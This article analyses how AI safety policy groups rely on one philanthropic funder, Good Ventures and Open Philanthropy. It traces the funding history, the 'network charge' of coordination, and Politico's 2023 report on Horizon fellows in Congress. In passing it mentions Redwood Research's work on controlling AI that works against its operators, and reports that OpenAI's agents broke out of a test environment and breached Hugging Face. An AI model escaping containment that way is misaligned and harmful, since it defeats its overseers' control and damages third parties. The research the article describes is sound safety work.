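# Reliance on one philanthropic funder as a political weakness of AI safety groups

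## The funder, the groups it pays and the charge against them

AI safety policy groups are think tanks, fellowships and advocacy bodies that work on government policy on severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence, such as AI-assisted biological weapons or systems that escape human control. In the United States, most of their philanthropic funding has come from one married couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose wealth comes from Facebook. Critics therefore argue that these organisations, despite their different names, boards and staff, are in effect one billionaire's operation, and that Washington should treat them that way.

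### Moskovitz, Tuna and the money

Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and left it to start the software company Asana. Tuna was a reporter at the Wall Street Journal when the two met on a blind date in 2009. They founded Good Ventures, their foundation, in 2011, and Tuna gave up journalism to run it. In *Our Story*, a letter on the foundation's website, the couple recall that most people told them to follow their passions, which was little help because they had no fixed cause. A conversation with Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, changed their approach. He explained that iodine deficiency is a leading cause of intellectual disability and that adding iodine to salt prevents it cheaply. The couple wondered how many other problems were like that and set up a project with GiveWell to find out.

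The project became Open Philanthropy, an independent organisation from June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Its adherents compare causes before choosing one, which led some of them from malaria nets to less certain problems such as pandemics and advanced AI. Many early funders and staff of AI safety groups came from the movement. Tuna found it through a book, *The Life You Can Save*, according to the encyclopedia article *Good Ventures*, and its influence is plain in how the couple's advisers pick causes. Coefficient Giving (2025) names three criteria: how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little philanthropic money it already attracts, and how far more money would help. Because the second criterion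 favors causes with little other funding, a very rich donor who follows it will tend to become the dominant funder of the causes they choose.

AI is only part of this giving. Good Ventures has distributed more than $5 billion since it began. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving expected to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities that GiveWell recommends. At the end of November, Reid (2026) announced a good deal more for the same purpose in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*. Some AI policy groups could hardly exist without this donor, which could drop all of them and still be among the largest givers in global health.

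### Who pays for a grant

Good Ventures has no full-time staff. Usually, Open Philanthropy's staff investigate a possible grantee and write a recommendation, and Good Ventures decides whether to accept it and pay the grant. Both organisations then generally list the grant in their public databases. Good Ventures reports that in 2023 it made $575 million in grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation and around $4 million in other grants, so the recommended grants made up over 99 percent of its giving.

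Open Philanthropy's staff chose grantees but did not control the money, so the usual phrase "Open Philanthropy funded X" can mislead. When Good Ventures stopped funding several lines of work in 2024, it wrote that the decision was made by the foundation "and not by the staff of Open Philanthropy". The phrase also suggests that the money was always Moskovitz's and Tuna's, which has become less true. Tuna said in the Stanford Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that the organisation directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025.

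Readers can also count the same donor twice. The 2025 Washington Examiner article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* listed $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy to one fellowship programme and then $11.8 million from Good Ventures, "another nonprofit organization" of the couple's. A reader could easily conclude that the programme had two backers.

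The donors and the adviser are still closely tied. Open Philanthropy's page *Governance*, which predates its change of name to Coefficient Giving, says the couple covers its operating costs. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists several bodies that award grants, including a public charity, donor-advised funds (accounts through which a donor recommends gifts) and a social welfare organisation. The staff who recommend the grants work for a separate company that makes none. But Tuna chairs that company's four-person board and Moskovitz sits on it, and Coefficient Giving's page *Dustin Moskovitz* still describes them as its main funders. Critics who treat Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy as one organisation are therefore mostly right about where the money comes from, although they are wrong about how grants are made.

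### What kinds of groups receive it

The groups do different kinds of work. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University whose researchers publish analysis and testify to Congress. It received $55 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation before its 2019 launch and another $42 million in 2021.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a fellowship that pays people with technical knowledge to work temporarily in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A 1970 law on staff exchanges allows nonprofits to do this. This is the programme in the Washington Examiner's article.

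Redwood Research is a research nonprofit that studies, among other things, how to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it is working against its operators. Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood about $36.6 million in November 2025. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and breached the AI company Hugging Face, Redwood was one of two outside organisations OpenAI brought in to investigate, TNW reported.

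The Center for AI Safety does both research and public advocacy. It is best known for organising a letter in May 2023 that warned of a "risk of extinction from AI", which senior people at the leading AI companies signed. Some months earlier, it had received a $5.2 million grant on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.

The donor funds analysis at CSET and experiments at Redwood, and anyone can read and criticize the results. It also funds Horizon fellows, who work in senators' offices, where outsiders seldom see what they write or say. This is one reason the fellowships have drawn more suspicion than the laboratories.

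### The network charge and its three claims

The network charge is the claim that groups paid by the same donor are in effect one coordinated operation serving that donor. Its fullest early statement came in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Written out as an argument, it has three premises:

1. Common money: many of the organisations that advise the US government on severe AI risks draw much of their income from one donor.
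2. Common direction: that donor steers what the organisations work on and what they recommend.
3. Financial gain: the donor, or companies in which the donor has invested, would profit from the policies they recommend.

Critics conclude that when five groups that share a funder give Congress the same advice, Congress has heard from one interested party and should discount it accordingly.

The premises do not depend on one another. A foundation can fund a think tank without directing it, or steer it towards policies that will cost the foundation money. Common funding and common direction would together be enough to show that the five voices are not independent. Financial gain adds a motive and turns a complaint about pluralism into one about corruption.

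Retellings tend to merge the claims of common funding, steering and corporate interest. The reporting documented common funding best. Fortune (2023), summarising the Politico report within days, combined steering and corporate interest when it described an organisation with ties to leading AI firms "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The economics blog Naked Capitalism published a commentary headlined *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), and alleged in the rest of the headline that the purpose was AI policy in Silicon Valley's favour.

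**Common money** is the easiest of the three to check because the funder publishes its grants. Those records give the size of each grant but not the recipient's budget, so anyone who wants to show dependence has to compare the grant with the group's total income for the same years. Politico addressed the funder's share of income when it reported that CSET's funding came almost entirely from Open Philanthropy. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it has "many donors", which may well be true, but one of them could still be paying for most of the work.

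Showing **common direction** would require different evidence: a message in which the funder tells a group what to recommend, a grant condition tying money to a policy position, or positions so uniform across groups that independent judgement could not plausibly explain them. Either of the first two would be close to decisive. Uniformity is much harder to interpret, because a funder that picks grantees who already share its worries will get similar conclusions from them without instructing them.

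This kind of selection is real influence, and Coefficient Giving practises it openly. Tuna described the AI safety programme to Stanford PACS as a single plan that combines tests of what advanced systems can do, technical and policy safeguards, and a supply of trained people for government and elsewhere. In September 2026 the organisation went further with *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to launch new AI safety initiatives on problems "that no one owns". A funder that helps decide which organisations exist shapes the debate even if it never reads a draft. But the strong form of the charge requires the funder to dictate what those organisations conclude, and helping to create them does not amount to that.

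Visible disagreement counts against the strong form of the charge. The Washington Examiner, in an article hostile to Horizon, noted that some Horizon fellows had published essays against the apocalyptic arguments and against burdensome AI regulation. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported an "acrimonious split" between Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, and the safety movement that helped create it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that both belong to a single operation. Grantees may still hold back criticism that they expect a donor to dislike, but such self-censorship leaves no documents that either side could use as evidence.

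A charge of **financial gain** requires proving the most facts. Someone connected to the funder must hold shares in an AI company, the policies the groups recommend must raise the value of those shares, and the proceeds must go to someone with influence over the groups.

Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times article which reported that he and his wife moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. If the report is right, it refutes the crude version of the charge, that Moskovitz pays for lobbying to make himself richer.

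This does not answer the institutional version of the charge. Bass (2026), a critic writing on X, argued that Good Ventures holds the Anthropic shares, that their value had passed $7.7 billion, and that the foundation's money pays both for groups that warn about AI and for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. On this view, all of them need Anthropic to succeed. The figures are Bass's own. If they are roughly correct, the funder has more to give when Anthropic prospers. They do not show that any evaluator has softened a finding for that reason, which Bass assumes in describing METR as being "on Anthropic's payroll". Some gains from AI shares also go to causes other than AI. In October 2026, the Against Malaria Foundation announced in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) that it would receive some of them.

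Critics most often take for granted the link between policy and share price. They usually have in mind regulatory capture, in which a company or industry shapes rules to serve its own interests, for instance by burdening smaller rivals. Some safety rules could help Anthropic in this way, but others would plainly hurt it. Moskovitz told the New York Times that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down", and a real slowdown would probably cost Anthropic's shareholders a great deal. Critics therefore have to argue the claim rule by rule.

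### Why one dominant donor is a weakness anyway

Suppose that the funder never interferes and never makes a cent. The groups would still have a political problem.

Relying on one funder is a weakness partly because a reporter who has traced one grant to Moskovitz already has most of the story about every other grantee. The material also stays usable for years. The Washington Examiner's 2025 article repeated, word for word, an ethics campaigner's complaint about Horizon that Politico had printed two years earlier. Critics of a group with unfamiliar backers would have to do new research.

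Critics also attribute the donor's politics to the groups he funds. Moskovitz is one of the country's biggest Democratic donors. When the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation summarised the Politico report, it called the funder a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organisation. InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles nonprofits, lists Coefficient Giving under the couple's "grantmaking network". Horizon was also linked to the donor's politics, although by the Washington Examiner's count it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The label "effective altruism" similarly ties the groups to their funder. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, conceded in 2026 that the term "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point".

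One funder's decision can defund many groups at once. The lines of work that Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024 made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking, and the foundation said the choice did not reflect on the value of the work, but this was little comfort to grantees with no other large donor. The political danger is that opponents could weaken the whole field by putting pressure on one funder. A hostile committee or press campaign could cut off a dozen think tanks, without refuting their work, by making the couple behind Good Ventures tired of funding them.

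This political weakness differs from the financial risk, which every charity runs, that a grant ends and staff lose their jobs. AI safety groups face an unusual form of that risk because so much of their funders' wealth now moves with AI share prices. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people in the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years, and one answered that the chance was "not that low". Reserves, longer grants or a second funder would all help a group survive such a fall.

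Financial reserves don't reduce the political weakness, because relying on one funder hurts a group politically even while the funding continues. A bigger grant from Good Ventures makes a group financially safer but also gives its critics a larger figure to cite. A grant from another donor reduces the weakness only if the public sees that donor as separate, and much of the new money that AI safety groups expect will come from people who own shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

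## How one fortune came to pay for most of the field, 2015 to 2022

In 2014 two institutes did nearly all the work on risks from superhuman AI: the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Together they spent $1.75 million that year, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), so a single donor could have doubled the field with $2 million. In 2022 one couple was paying for most of a much larger field, partly because they came early and partly because the one donor who might have matched them went bankrupt.

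### An early bet on a neglected cause

Open Philanthropy started funding AI safety in 2015 when, by its own later account, few other philanthropists were interested. Holden Karnofsky, who ran it, set out his reasons in 2016. He saw at least a 10 percent chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. He expected mostly good results, but he thought misuse or a major accident could cause a global catastrophe. The funder's criteria for choosing causes strongly favored a problem with such high stakes and so few donors.

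Other donors contributed too, including Elon Musk, who gave $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. AI Impacts credited the institute's grants with the growth of small technical projects the following year. Spending across the field was about $6.6 million in 2016 and was forecast to reach $10.5 million in 2017. Both totals include rough guesses for safety researchers at Google DeepMind and other laboratories, and neither separates the money by donor.

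Open Philanthropy was cautious with MIRI at first. It recommended $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about the institute's research agenda, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support* (2017). In October 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, and the yearly share of $1.25 million equaled about 70 percent of MIRI's 2016 budget. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) records a grant of $1,995,425 to FHI in March 2017. That was more than the entire field had spent in 2014.

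### $30 million for OpenAI

These sums were small compared with the $30 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for OpenAI in early 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory a little over a year old. The grant was public by 31 March, the date Naik gives in *Open Philanthropy Project* for a Facebook post about it. At the rate of spending forecast for 2017, $30 million would have funded the whole field for almost three years.

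Karnofsky later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the grant included a seat on OpenAI's board for a few years, so that Open Philanthropy could help govern the laboratory at a crucial early stage. The seat matters more to the network charge than the size of the grant does. Critics who say that the funder directs its grantees usually have to infer it, but here the funder openly obtained a vote. Still, a board seat at a laboratory is poor evidence of how the funder treats think tanks. The grant also does little to support the claim of financial gain, because it was a donation to a nonprofit and gave Moskovitz and Tuna no shares in the business that OpenAI became.

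The grant is awkward for the funder's supporters too. Karnofsky acknowledged in the same interview that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world. If they are right, the largest early gift in the name of AI safety helped build one of the companies that other grantees now want governments to restrain.

### Policy groups started from almost nothing

Spending on AI strategy, the category closest to policy work in the AI Impacts figures, grew by only about 20 percent in 2016, while spending across the field doubled. The only sizeable centre for strategy work was built around FHI. A group at Yale worked on the global politics of AI for little or no pay.

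Open Philanthropy filled this gap with large grants. Its $55 million grant to launch CSET was more than five times what AI Impacts had expected the whole field to spend in 2017. It later funded the RAND Corporation as well. The policy side of the field therefore depended on one donor almost from the start.

Policy groups also had fewer alternatives than technical researchers when they lost a grant. A technical researcher could look for a job at an AI company. McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023, updated 2025) estimates that four companies, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, spend around $32 million a year on safety. A think tank that advises Congress on how to regulate those companies can hardly take their money without inviting accusations of regulatory capture. That left policy groups dependent on foundations, few of which were interested in funding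 them.

### Estimates of the funder's share

The available estimates come from people in or close to effective altruism, and each of them counted something different.

80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that grew out of the effective altruism movement, estimated in *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) that giving on AI risk came to $40 million in 2019, about a tenth of the movement's donations. Benjamin Todd, who made the estimate, warned readers to treat it as extremely rough. He averaged the grants in Open Philanthropy's database from 2017 to 2019, because large grants often cover several years, and guessed that other donors gave $30 million a year to all causes concerned with the long-term future or with building the movement. He did not publish Open Philanthropy's share of the AI funding, but his figures allow a rough calculation. Open Philanthropy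 supplied about 75 percent of the $40 million if a third of the other donors' $30 million went to AI, and a little over 60 percent if half did.

Very few decisions produced that average. The OpenAI and CSET grants together came to $85 million, or about $28 million a year over the three years.

McAleese added up the published grants of the larger funds instead. By that count, Open Philanthropy had given about $336 million to AI safety since 2017, out of $2.8 billion for all causes. The next three funds together had given about $95 million. These totals run past 2022 and can't be used to work out a separate figure for that year. In McAleese's donor-by-donor table for 2024, Open Philanthropy accounts for $63.6 million of $111.2 million, or 57 percent. The table also includes grants from the US National Science Foundation and from AI companies. Without those, Open Philanthropy's share is about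 72 percent.

| Period | Who estimated | What was counted | Open Philanthropy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2017 | AI Impacts | Spending by the whole field, including companies; near-term policy left out | No split by donor |
| 2019 | 80,000 Hours | Gifts on AI risk by donors in effective altruism | Roughly 60–75%, worked out from the published figures |
| 2017 to about 2023 | McAleese | AI safety grants by four large funds | About 78%, worked out from the published totals |
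| 2024 | McAleese | AI safety grants, including government and company money | 57%, or about 72% for philanthropy alone |

These figures cover the whole field and don't separate policy groups from technical research. The share was probably higher for policy groups. CSET alone had received $97 million by 2021, nearly twice what the second-largest funder gave to all AI safety work in its first several years.

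The percentages also depend on the definition of AI safety. McAleese left out work on privacy, fairness, jobs and disinformation, which other foundations support, so the main funder's share of all philanthropy on AI policy would be smaller. McAleese's chart also omits the cryptocurrency, worth $665 million at the time, that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. Counting the whole gift in that year would change the percentages greatly, although the institute had spent little of it by 2022.

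A group can depend on a funder for a larger share of its budget than that funder provides across the field. Around the turn of 2025, Todd estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that Good Ventures provided more than half of philanthropic AI safety money, but that organisations eligible for its grants often got 80 percent of their funding from it. The two figures are compatible because other donors supported the groups that Good Ventures would not fund. The funder broadly agrees with this picture, with Coefficient Giving describing Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding".

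### The donor who appeared and vanished

For most of 2022, the field's reliance on one funder seemed about to change. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had become a billionaire with the stated aim of giving his money away according to effective altruist principles. His foundation launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. By August, McAleese estimates, it had given about $32 million to AI safety projects. By comparison, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in all of 2023.

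The grants McAleese lists went mostly to research. The largest was $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant. A Cornell mathematician received $1.5 million for theoretical work, and $250,000 paid for a survey on when AI would exceed human performance. If the list is typical, the Future Fund had done little to broaden the funding of groups in Washington before it closed.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 and the fund shut down. Many recipients of money paid after 11 August had to return it. The greater loss was expected future giving, which *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) put at several hundred million dollars a year across all the movement's causes. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) records a $5.16 million grant to the Center for AI Safety in the same month as the bankruptcy. The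 timing may be a coincidence, but from then on Open Philanthropy was the only obvious funder for a group that needed several million dollars.

In a 2024 online discussion, after Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding some areas, Moskovitz wrote that when FTX arrived "it felt like plurality was happening", and that once it was gone he became "quite fixated on this topic again". Another participant replied that two donors had never been enough. Moskovitz said he had thought of FTX only as momentum, not as sufficient, and that he no longer felt it was true that "tomorrow, there will be more of us".

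He also doubted that a second foundation had protected him while it lasted. To outsiders, he wrote, he was "just another 'adherent of SBF's [Bankman-Fried's] worldview'". This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that more donors will answer the network charge. FTX and Good Ventures had separate fortunes and staff, but their donors came to AI through the same movement and had both invested in Anthropic. Moskovitz took part in an investment in the company in 2021, and Bankman-Fried and other FTX employees led another, of $580 million, in 2022. A critic could have described two billionaires with one agenda about as easily as one, and Bankman-Fried turned out to be a fraudster.

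### Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The main remaining alternative was Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype. Since 2019 Tallinn has given largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which invites applications in rounds and asks outside recommenders to judge them. McAleese ranks the SFF second among AI safety funders and puts Tallinn's net worth at about $900 million, compared with more than $12 billion for Moskovitz.

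SFF gave roughly $18 million in 2022 and was on course to give at least $30 million in 2023, according to *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*. Its giving fell to about $20 million in 2024, by McAleese's count. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) lists $35 million across 89 grants for 2025 and an expected $30 million for 2026.

SFF gives less than Open Philanthropy in total, and its grants are also smaller. Its average grant for AI safety was $274,000 by McAleese's count, about a sixth of Open Philanthropy's average of $1.67 million. Grants of that size can keep a small research group going but cannot replace the main funder of a think tank with dozens of staff. Tallinn therefore did less for the larger policy groups than his rank as second-largest funder suggests.

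SFF supported many of the same organisations. Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center and FAR AI all received money from both funders, so they could truthfully say they had more than one backer. But someone looking for a network would notice the overlap, and would also find that Tallinn led the 2021 investment in Anthropic and Moskovitz took part in it.

Smaller funds diversified the field's funding less than they appeared to. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes modest grants to individuals and new projects, received about 40 percent of its 2022 income from Open Philanthropy. Its chair, Asya Bergal, also worked at Open Philanthropy. In 2023 the two organisations set out to become more independent of each other, and Bergal gave up the chair. Until then, a researcher with grants from both nominally had two funders, but much of the money came from the couple behind Open Philanthropy.

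### Who was to blame

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong, holds Open Philanthropy largely responsible for how concentrated the funding became. He wrote in the 2024 discussion that he had worked for years on projects to bring in other donors, mainly SFF and the later programme Lightspeed Grants. Open Philanthropy declined to fund them and, he said, repeatedly discouraged him from working on them.

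One reader found this puzzling because Tallinn, an independent donor, was already paying for both projects. If Open Philanthropy had also funded them, they would have become another channel for the fortune that paid for most of the field, with no obvious gain in the diversity of funding.

Habryka replied that he had never asked for money to give away. He wanted help with the cost of building and running Lightspeed, which he had designed so that donors other than Tallinn could use it. He conceded that leaving Tallinn to pay was "not a crazy decision". He thought the discouragement had done more harm, and said it came mostly from conversations with Open Philanthropy's staff and people close to them. For example, he said that after six months of delay on a funding request, Open Philanthropy told him it would support only LessWrong, without having asked how much the other work would cost.

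Moskovitz replied that he was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy "may have actively dissuaded" Habryka, and he agreed that the field had lost valuable time and energy. He wrote that he would "accept a good deal of responsibility" for that. He did not confirm the conversations, which he had no part in. He has since deleted his account, so the site now lists his side of the exchange as anonymous.

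Habryka is not a neutral witness, since Lightcone was among the groups that lost Good Ventures' support in 2024 and he thinks Open Philanthropy's work as a whole does more harm than good. He made the wider case on a podcast episode, *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, which its hosts called pretty one-sided; Open Philanthropy declined to appear and sent a written response. His account of the funding request is specific enough to take seriously, but it shows only that Open Philanthropy refused to invest in finding other donors, not that any large donor was ready to give and stayed away as a result. Such donors were scarce. In late 2023 a thinly traded prediction market gave only a 45 percent chance that a new one would put $50 million into existential risk and related causes by the end of 2024.

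By its own account, Open Philanthropy spent its first decade finding enough good grants to meet Good Ventures' spending goals. It had always meant to work with other donors later, and it dates the start of that work "in earnest" to 2024. Until then it had little immediate reason to seek more money, because it already had more than it could find projects to spend it on.

Many people in the movement thought the same way. Todd had argued in 2015 that money was growing faster than the number of people able to use it. In 2021 he wrote for 80,000 Hours that he had later begun to wonder whether this trend was reversing, because no new donor on Good Ventures' scale had appeared. Asset prices then soared, which seemed to show that it was not. One participant in the 2024 discussion regretted having steered people away from "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate, and blamed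 senior figures in the movement for relying on two funders and discouraging the search for others. On this account many people shared the fault, which fits the evidence better than Habryka's version does.

Good Ventures could have tried to create a rival funder by giving a large endowment to an independent grantmaker. Moskovitz wrote that he had once proposed this, but his team talked him out of it, arguing that critics would still hold him responsible for whatever the new body funded. He gave the example of San Francisco, where many people blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin. The connection was a 2019 grant to a group that backed Boudin in later years, and a public statement explaining this had changed few minds. Habryka thought an endowment would still have been worthwhile because it would have let other people make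 real decisions, even if Moskovitz still took the blame.

In 2026 Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, a new fund that uses SFF's method of choosing grants and aims to run four rounds a year. *AI safety funder bulletin* reported that the fund expected to give away $20 million that year. Its first backers include Tallinn and Moskovitz.

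## October 2023: Politico's report on AI fellows in Congress

On 13 October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* by Brendan Bordelon, who covers lobbying by the technology industry. The article described what Open Philanthropy was funding in Washington. Open Philanthropy had been the field's only very large funder since FTX collapsed eleven months earlier. According to *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles*, the article was part of a series on AI safety groups and effective altruism that Bordelon began late that year.

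Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of "more than a dozen AI fellows" through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation: the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat with plans to license AI developers. Bordelon also found current or former fellows at think tanks, the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

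The phrase "more than a dozen" covers all of these places, and only six of those he named are in Congress. The first cohort leaned even more towards think tanks. Open Philanthropy (2022) lists 15 fellows, of whom ten went to think tanks and similar organisations, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. Still, the programme had a lot of reach for its size, because in its second year it had someone in the office of each of Schumer's three lieutenants.

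### How the fellowship began

Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, is a political scientist who worked briefly as a contractor for OpenAI and then helped launch CSET. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled that CSET kept meeting people who understood AI but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, and he knew of few programmes that would train them. Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, agreed to try a fellowship. Zwetsloot had no nonprofit and had never run one, so Open Philanthropy housed the project.

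The fellowship opened in 2021 as the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. The "nearly $3 million" in Bordelon's article is a grant of $2,869,940 from January 2022, which paid for the first cohort and for running the programme. Horizon became a separate nonprofit later that year and took over the fellowship.

Most fellows in the second round were to receive $105,000 a year plus $15,000 towards health care, according to Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*. Open Philanthropy planned to pay some first-round fellows directly, through scholarship grants, and others through a think tank or partner organisation. Bordelon's claim that the funder was paying fellows' salaries was close to literally true for that first cohort.

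Such payments are legal. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies exchange staff temporarily with outside bodies such as state governments and universities. A nonprofit can also lend someone to the government and keep paying their salary, and Politico reported that this extends to fellows on Capitol Hill. The host gets an expert without spending its own budget, so demand is high. When Open Philanthropy planned its fellowship, it noted that 100 congressional offices had competed for 30 fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) in 2019. The critics in Bordelon's report thought the law allowed too much, but none accused Horizon of breaking it.

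### From a grant to a licence

The article's argument runs from a grant to a commercial benefit in five steps, and the evidence gets thinner along the way.

| Step | Evidence in the article | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Grant: Open Philanthropy funds the fellowship | Public grant record | Common money |
| Salary: the money pays people who work in government | Horizon's list of fellows; the funder's own description | Common money |
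| Placement: fellows join the offices that are writing AI law | Horizon's website; the offices' replies | Common direction, if the funder chose the offices |
| Policy: fellows move those offices towards licensing AI developers | Critics' judgement | Common direction |
| Benefit: licensing protects OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors | Critics' judgement, which the funder disputed | Financial gain |

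Zwetsloot said that Horizon does not direct fellows to particular offices, and the programme's published rules are consistent with this. Fellows had to find a host that would accept them, and anyone who failed to do so within the matching period had to leave. Staff did advise fellows on which offices might suit them and introduced them to hiring managers, so they could have steered people towards Schumer's circle. But the senators drafting AI bills also had the most use for an AI expert, which may fully explain the placements.

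Bordelon had some evidence that fellows worked on policy. Open Philanthropy's own description of the congressional track included drafting legislation and educating members. Photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI that September showed at least two fellows, from Rounds's and Heinrich's offices.

The offices described the fellows' roles as more modest. Heinrich's spokesperson said the fellow always worked under senior aides. Young's said its fellow dealt mainly with biotechnology and had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". The fellow at Senate Commerce had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law that subsidises American chipmaking and research, before the committee hired that person permanently. The most important question was whether Blumenthal's fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and his office would not say. That refusal does not show that a fellow wrote any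 part of the plan. The article's clearest example of someone promoting licensing to congressional staff was a RAND researcher, not a Horizon fellow in the Senate.

### Would licensing have helped OpenAI and Anthropic?

Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley had proposed requiring companies to get a government license to work on advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Bordelon that only some companies could cope with such a regime, so it would entrench those already ahead. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, agreed that any limit on who may work on "risky" AI would favor today's leaders.

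Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, countered that rules aimed at the most powerful models would burden companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He argued that start-ups and independent researchers would gain an advantage because their less dangerous systems would be exempt.

These arguments are about different competitors. Levine meant small firms that will never build a leading model, and a narrow licence would indeed not affect them. Raji's point holds better for a company trying to catch up with the leaders, because that company would face a new cost just as it became a serious rival. How much this would protect the leaders depends on the price of a licence and which models need one, and nobody in the article gave a figure for either. Regulatory capture was a reasonable worry about the Blumenthal-Hawley plan, but a law can help a company even if nobody promoted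 it for that reason.

The two companies acted as though their interests differed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had urged Congress to adopt licensing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Of the two companies, Moskovitz had invested only in Anthropic.

Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic is the only connection in the article through which he could have profited from an AI company's success. Altman led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company, Asana, in 2016, but this gave Moskovitz no share of OpenAI. The 2017 grant to OpenAI was a donation. Moskovitz told Politico that any return on his Anthropic investment would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work".

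The other ties were personal or institutional. Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive, sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been roommates with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI policy, was one of Anthropic's four board members. Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company.

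Bordelon missed that Open Philanthropy, when the fellowship opened in 2021, named Muehlhauser as its programme officer and as the person who would answer questions about the funder's vision for it. This detail would have helped Bordelon's case, because it means that by October 2023 the person who had overseen the fellowship for the funder was also a director of a company that AI legislation would affect. Levine's answer doesn't fully resolve the conflict, since a director owes duties to the company whether or not he owns shares. Nothing suggests that Muehlhauser ever told a fellow what to do.

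### Conflicts of interest and disclosure

Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. He also said they should not draft laws or brief lawmakers where their backers might gain.

The first restriction would apply far beyond AI. In its original announcement of the fellowship, Open Philanthropy listed the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's Health Policy Fellowship as a comparable programme. A health foundation that pays for health policy fellows plainly has an interest in health policy. Zwetsloot and Levine told Bordelon that AAAS and another nonprofit, TechCongress, also pay for technology fellows in Congress. Someone could accept Stretton's rule and stop all these programmes, but they would then be objecting to privately paid fellows in general.

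His second restriction fits Horizon's case better because Moskovitz had a stake in Anthropic. Levine called the idea that money motivated the funder or its grantees "misguided". He may well have been right, but conflict-of-interest rules exist so that nobody has to judge motives.

Stretton's most quoted remark, that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress", also claimed more than Politico had reported. Politico had added the word "industry" in brackets. Open Philanthropy advised a donor who had put money into one AI company, but no AI company was paying the fellows.

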